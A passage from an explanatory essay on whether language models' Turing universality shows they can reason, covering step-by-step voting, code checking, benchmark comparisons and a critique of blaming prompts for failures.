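| Binary search | 5–20 | 41–70 | 89.2% |

Before this training, the model scored between 14 and 39 per cent on the last three tasks at these lengths. The repeated values helped most when a step depended on much earlier results. Without them, accuracy fell from 84.4 to 67.6 per cent on the longest population problems, but by only two percentage points on comparing numbers.

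In principle this method works for any algorithm, because any program can print its steps. But training on some tasks did little to improve the model's performance on others, even ones that use the same type of algorithm, so the trained model is not a general interpreter. A universal machine needs only a new program on its tape to carry out a new task. Hua and colleagues noted that some commercial models, such as o4-mini, already solved these problems well without the special training.

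### Voting on each step

Another approach is to expect mistakes from the model and correct them before they can spread. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the whole solution rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks.

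Meyerson and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 mini a separate request for each move. Each request contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to give the next move and the resulting position. Software collected several answers to each request and accepted one when it had appeared three more times than any other.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case for voting. The right answer then gets k votes ahead first with probability

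p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If each sampled answer is correct with probability p = 0.999 and the winning answer must lead by k = 3 votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, which gives a 99.9 per cent chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. Raising k to 4 would be enough for a billion moves, because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

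Voting works much less well on long answers. At the same accuracy per step, only about one in 22,000 complete solutions to a 10,000-step problem would be correct, so the correct solution would hardly ever appear twice. Consistent with this, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting over whole responses gave only marginal gains.

Voting also fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. About one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter ones. The software therefore discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asked the model again. One move took 18 rounds to settle, but the system completed the puzzle without error.

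Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and the software kept track of the position. The experiment therefore shows that a model's execution errors can be controlled when people have already divided the task into steps the model usually gets right. Finding such a division automatically remains an open problem.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a language model itself controlled the procedure for calculating an MD5 hash, a 128-bit fingerprint of a piece of data. The procedure is a long chain of operations that each depend on earlier results, and a single wrong bit would almost certainly change the hash. In the most demanding version, other language models carried out the basic operations, such as adding and rotating 32-bit numbers, and together the models computed the whole hash. Ordinary code checked the values for the analysis but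 never supplied them.

### Checking with code

Voting is unnecessary when a program can check a step. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (*Catch It Where It Happens*, 2026) used a computer algebra system to check each line of a model's mathematical derivation as it was written. When a check failed, the software flagged the mistake and the model continued from there. This raised the accuracy of three openly available models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points and used 6 to 7 per cent more tokens. The gain was modest, perhaps partly because a derivation can be valid at every step and still not reach the answer.

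Instead of working through 128 transitions itself, a model could also write a short Turing machine simulator and run it. Lima and colleagues' software includes one. If a model writes a correct simulator 97 per cent of the time, it will get about 97 per cent of the answers right whether the machine runs for 128 transitions or 128 million. Adding an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program, also makes the combined system universal, as it does for agents that can run Python.

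The test then measures whether the model can write a correct program from a description, give it the right input and interpret the output. The model can still make mistakes. Working by hand, it might misread a rule once in 44 transitions, but if it copies the rule wrongly into a program, the program will misapply it every time. That consistency makes the error easier to find by testing the program on a few short examples.

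A language model can't hand every step of a long computation to a code interpreter. Sinha and colleagues point out that many reasoning steps are too vague to write as code, and that calling the right tools in the right order also requires reliable execution. For example, an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls has to keep track of what it has done.

### Long execution and other tasks

A model that makes its first error at the 60th transition has already applied the rule table correctly 59 times, so its failure is weak evidence that it didn't understand the rules and no evidence about whether it could have devised them. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that people shouldn't mistake failures of execution for an inability to reason. These failures also don't show a fixed limit of transformers, since more training or more reasoning before each answer can greatly reduce them.

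Wu and colleagues found that execution and performance on other tests tend to go together. Across 12 leading models, the correlation between TMBench scores and average scores on three mathematics and science tests was 0.88. This doesn't show that one ability depends on the other, because stronger models tend to be better at most things. There are also large exceptions, as a comparison with AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, shows:

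| Model | Tag systems run without error | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 92.0% |
| Grok 3 | 86% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 48.1% |
| o3-mini | 7% | 87.3% |

DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with extra training in reasoning, did much better than V3 at mathematics but much worse at running tag systems. o3-mini, which was not among the 12 models in the correlation, failed on nearly all the tag systems but solved most of the competition problems. Wu and colleagues generally limited responses to 16,384 tokens, which may have cut off some models that reason at length. Even so, a low score on this test doesn't rule out skill at hard mathematics.

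The failures matter most in work where every step depends on the one before, a single error ruins the result and nobody checks the steps in between, such as keeping a long set of accounts without software. They matter less if a mistake becomes visible and the model can correct it. For example, a test may reveal an error in a programmer's first draft, and the finished program can still be right. Lima and colleagues' measure would count that as a failure at the first error.

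## Does it follow that a universal system can reason?

Some researchers argue that mistakes like those in the previous section do not count against a language model's ability to reason, because the model is universal. The argument has five steps:

1. A language model that can keep adding to a stored text is universal.
2. Reasoning is something a computer can do.
3. A universal system can do anything a computer can do, given the right input.
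4. Some prompt therefore makes the model reason.
5. The model can therefore reason, and when it fails, the fault lies in the prompt.

Alex Lewandowski, Marlos Machado and Dale Schuurmans give the most developed version in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. They were responding to reports that language models cannot plan, reason logically or correct their own errors. In their view, such a failure "can, in principle, be attributed to a failure of prompt engineering". *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) lists a related result under the slogan "prompting is Turing complete".

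The first four steps hold up fairly well if the stored text can grow without limit. But step 4 shows very little, and step 5 does not follow from it.

### Universality without training

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans tested models on a universal Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. Each rule reads two symbols and adds one, except 14 that add two.

Schuurmans had earlier run a similar test on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but that model is no longer available to check. The new test used Llama 4, whose weights are public. The prompt contains the whole rule table, with each symbol written as a pair of tokens. An automated search found the prompt by trial and error, using the rules Llama got wrong as feedback. With the final prompt, Llama applied all 1,857 rules correctly.

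The second experiment used small networks with random weights, which the researchers never changed. Some networks used attention, some were recurrent, and some adjusted a set of internal weights as they processed input. For each one, the researchers trained an encoder network and a decoder network. The encoder turned each symbol into a list of numbers for the random network to process, and the decoder turned such lists back into symbols. Together, they form a codebook.

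Every training update used all 1,857 rules. The researchers tried 30 random starting points and allowed up to 20,000 updates, though some runs needed only about 1,000. With lists of 64 numbers, every run produced a codebook that made the random network apply every rule correctly.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a language model's programmability, which is how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want. They also conclude that the model's computational power does not come from training.

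### How much does the codebook do?

The codebook stays the same for every input and translates one symbol at a time, so it meets the usual restrictions on encoders and does not run the computation in advance. The rules require combining two symbols, which the codebook can't do, so the random network must do it.

The rules, however, came from training the codebook. A random network contains no information about any particular Turing machine, and training changed nothing but the codebook. To see how a codebook can select a rule, suppose the frozen network computes f(x) = x² − 2 and the decoder picks whichever code is nearest to the result:

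| Code for 0 | Code for 1 | Result for 0 | Result for 1 | Effect on a bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2, which means 1 | 2, which is nearest to the code for 0 | inverts it |
| 2 | −1 | 2, which means 0 | −1, which means 1 | copies it |

The same function inverts bits with one codebook and copies them with another. The codebook in the experiment has 16,000 numbers, 64 each for 249 symbols and a stop marker. That is more than eight numbers per rule, which is plenty for fitting the table.

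The researchers tested the networks on the same 1,857 cases they had used for training. This is legitimate in a proof of universality, because the Lag system has no other cases, but it provides no evidence that a random network can handle anything outside the table. The experiment shows that training can fit a finite table around a random network, and that a table of this size is enough for universality if software stores the growing string.

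Llama showed skill in following a long table in its prompt. But universality doesn't depend on that skill, because the proof would also work with a lookup table in Llama's place.

### What it means that a prompt exists

Proving that a suitable input exists can be easy, even when nobody can identify it. Nobody knows whether P equals NP, but one of the programs "print yes" and "print no" answers the question correctly. Every universal system therefore has an input that makes it give the right answer.

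A more useful input would describe a method for finding the answer. To use a random network this way, someone would have to write the method as a program for the universal machine and translate that program into the codebook's symbols. If the method were good at proving theorems, whoever devised it would have done most of the difficult work.

A trained model may need only a short request, but the right prompt could be long and look like nonsense. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts are hard to write by hand and that long ones are also hard to find by automated search. Rice's theorem also rules out a general method for checking whether a candidate program computes the desired function.

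The computation may also take far too long. In Schuurmans and colleagues' earlier Lag system, a million steps of the universal machine, half of them moving right, would take about 490 billion calls to the model if the string had 100 symbols. At a thousand calls per second, that is more than 15 years. The universal machine would also need many of its own steps for each step of the program it interprets.

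A suitable prompt exists for every computable task, so anyone can blame the prompt for any failure on such a task. This explanation fits a model that fails every test just as well as one that misreads a single badly worded question. One could likewise blame the starting pattern when a run of the Game of Life fails to prove a theorem.

Blaming the prompt for a model's failure is informative only if someone can find a better prompt without already having the answer. This is sometimes possible, as when Meyerson and colleagues got a model to solve the Towers of Hanoi by asking for one move at a time. The prompt was only part of the improvement, though, because software also counted votes and kept track of the disks.

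Step 5 also relies on two meanings of "can". A new laptop with no software could play chess if someone installed a chess program, but people wouldn't ordinarily say it can play chess. Universality shows that a system would carry out a reasoning procedure if someone supplied one, but not that the system already has one or could find one.

### Is reasoning computable?

Step 2 resembles the computational theory of mind, which holds that the mind is a computational system. According to *The Computational Theory of Mind* (Rescorla, 2015), this was the orthodox view in cognitive science for many years, but rival theories have challenged it more recently. The argument from universality needs only the weaker claim that a computer can produce the results of reasoning, whether or not brains produce them by computing.

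Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence does not come from computation. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs their argument and defends the computational view against it. Landgrebe and Smith start from the fact that some complex systems are impossible to model accurately, partly because tiny initial differences lead to large ones later. People nevertheless cope with a world full of such systems. If brains were computers, the argument goes, people could cope only by modelling some of these systems accurately, so brains are not computers.

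The premise that a computer would need an accurate model is doubtful. A digital thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without predicting the weather, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. More complex programs can also respond to changes they did not predict.

Step 2 is well supported for formal mathematics. A program can list every possible text in order of length, run a proof checker on each and stop when it finds a proof of the desired statement. If the statement has a proof in the checker's system, this program will eventually find one.

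### An untrained network and a proof of VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The best-known example compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, the two also contain the same products and differ only in their plus and minus signs. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows only polynomially with the size of the table. The theorem implies that this is not true of the permanent for ordinary numbers.

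*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the proof, wrote a 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. OpenAI published another AI-written proof less than four hours later. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, notes that for more than forty years nobody had proved that computing the permanent of an m × m table needs more than about m² log m operations.

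A random network with a suitable codebook could in principle find a proof too. Its input would be the program that lists and checks every text, and it would eventually succeed because a proof exists. But if each of the 73,000 lines involved just ten yes-or-no choices, there would be 2^730,000 candidates, a number with about 220,000 digits. Even a proof a thousand times shorter would leave about 10^220 candidates.

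Nobody has published the results of the 1,857-rule test for Anthropic's internal model, but a model that can write 73,000 lines of correct Lean code can presumably look up pairs of symbols in a table. If so, it is universal in the same sense as the random network, and universality can't explain why Anthropic's model found a proof and the random network never would in practice. The explanation has to involve a difference between them, above all in their training.

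Part of the difference is that Claude is easier to program, since people can give it a problem in ordinary language. But that isn't enough when nobody knows which instructions would lead to a proof, so the model also had to supply mathematical knowledge and choose which approaches to try.

The term "programmability" could be stretched to cover those abilities too. Lewandowski and colleagues do something like this when they describe reasoning models as searching for better prompts on their own. Programmability would then include much of what people mean by reasoning, so saying that training improves only programmability would no longer make training seem less important.

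### Can a system reason without being universal?

A system may also be able to reason without being universal. Brains and laptops have finite memory, so strictly speaking neither is universal. Piccinini (2026) notes in *Allocentric Navigation is Computationally Universal* that paper, diagrams and other external objects can provide more storage.

But every argument that a person or machine has completed fitted into a finite amount of memory. The Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP, for example, takes up about 7 megabytes at 100 characters per line. A machine with a large enough fixed memory could find and check such a proof without being universal.

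Limits on a system's power can still be informative if they specify the resources involved. The cup problem, for example, is a good reason to let a transformer write down intermediate steps. The limit on comparing strings by summarising them guarantees failure only beyond about two megabytes for a million-token window, so it is irrelevant to most arguments people make.

### What universality refutes

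A universality proof is most useful for refuting claims that a type of system could never perform some computation, however much memory it had. For example, the Lag system is a counterexample to the claim that a system that only predicts the next token can't carry out an algorithm. It only chooses what to add to a string, and it can run every algorithm. If a model with this kind of loop fails at a computable task, the reason can't be that next-token prediction makes the task impossible in principle.

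Piccinini uses universality in this way in a debate about the brain. He proves that idealised versions of allocentric navigation are Turing complete. This kind of navigation relies on a mental map of where landmarks are relative to one another, instead of directions relative to the animal's own body. In one design, the positions of two movable markers act as counters, like the sliding blocks in Life. In another, a path of landmarks acts as a tape. Each landmark stores one of a finite number of items, and travelling between landmarks moves the head. A third design replaces the given path with landmarks that indicate only the directions to the next and previous ones. The animal could make these journeys in the world or only imagine them.

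Piccinini describes the mathematics as unsurprising, because earlier researchers had proved similar results for machines that move around graphs. He thinks the result matters because some cognitive scientists have argued that mechanisms like these are too weak to explain thought unless the brain also has a system of language-like symbols. His designs need only items the system can tell apart. He suggests that the brain's symbol processing might be built from the map-like resources neuroscientists have already found there.

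This answers the objection that maps are too weak in principle. It doesn't show that real brains can store and change items on a map exactly, because the proofs assume perfect storage and an unlimited map. Piccinini says that nobody should attribute these idealisations to animals, and that whether navigation explains thought is a separate empirical question. Short summaries can leave out these conditions. For example, Downes (2026), commenting on Piccinini's September blog post *Allocentric Navigation is Turing Complete, and Why It Matters*, describes the result as covering "anything you can do with logic or computation".

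In a recent textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) similarly call Pérez and colleagues' proof that transformers are Turing complete encouraging. They note that language models have difficulty managing state, which means keeping track of how things stand as a task proceeds, and that this might suggest transformers are not Turing complete. Because the proof indicates that there is no fundamental obstacle, they suggest that the solution may be to find the right prompt or training data. They also warn that something possible in theory may be neither easy nor efficient.

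The proof removes one possible explanation for the difficulty, but it gives no reason to expect that suitable training data exist. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues studied that question in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), using an idealised model of training. The learner sees correct chains of thought up to a certain length and chooses a simple transformer that fits them all. They asked whether that transformer would also continue much longer chains correctly.

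With a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of encoding position, Kraus and colleagues could guarantee learning that works at greater lengths only if the problem is in TC⁰, the class that limits single-pass transformers. Under these conditions, the extra power of chain of thought does not carry over to such learning. The main obstacles are copying arbitrary text and finding the latest value written on a square of the tape.

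Two changes to the format overcome these obstacles. First, each square gets its own label, so the model can identify it without counting positions. Second, the model records changes instead of values. If a square starts at 0 and the record shows two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, the square now holds 1. The model can therefore work out the current value by counting changes, without finding the latest entry.

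Kraus and colleagues proved that, in their idealised model, both changes together let a transformer learn to simulate any Turing machine on longer computations than it saw in training. The labels require a vocabulary that grows with the tape, so the guarantee applies to a family of increasingly large systems rather than to one fixed system. In experiments, the new formats also improved length generalisation in small transformers trained from scratch. Similar changes to prompts helped existing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so some of those models' failures were due to how they were prompted.
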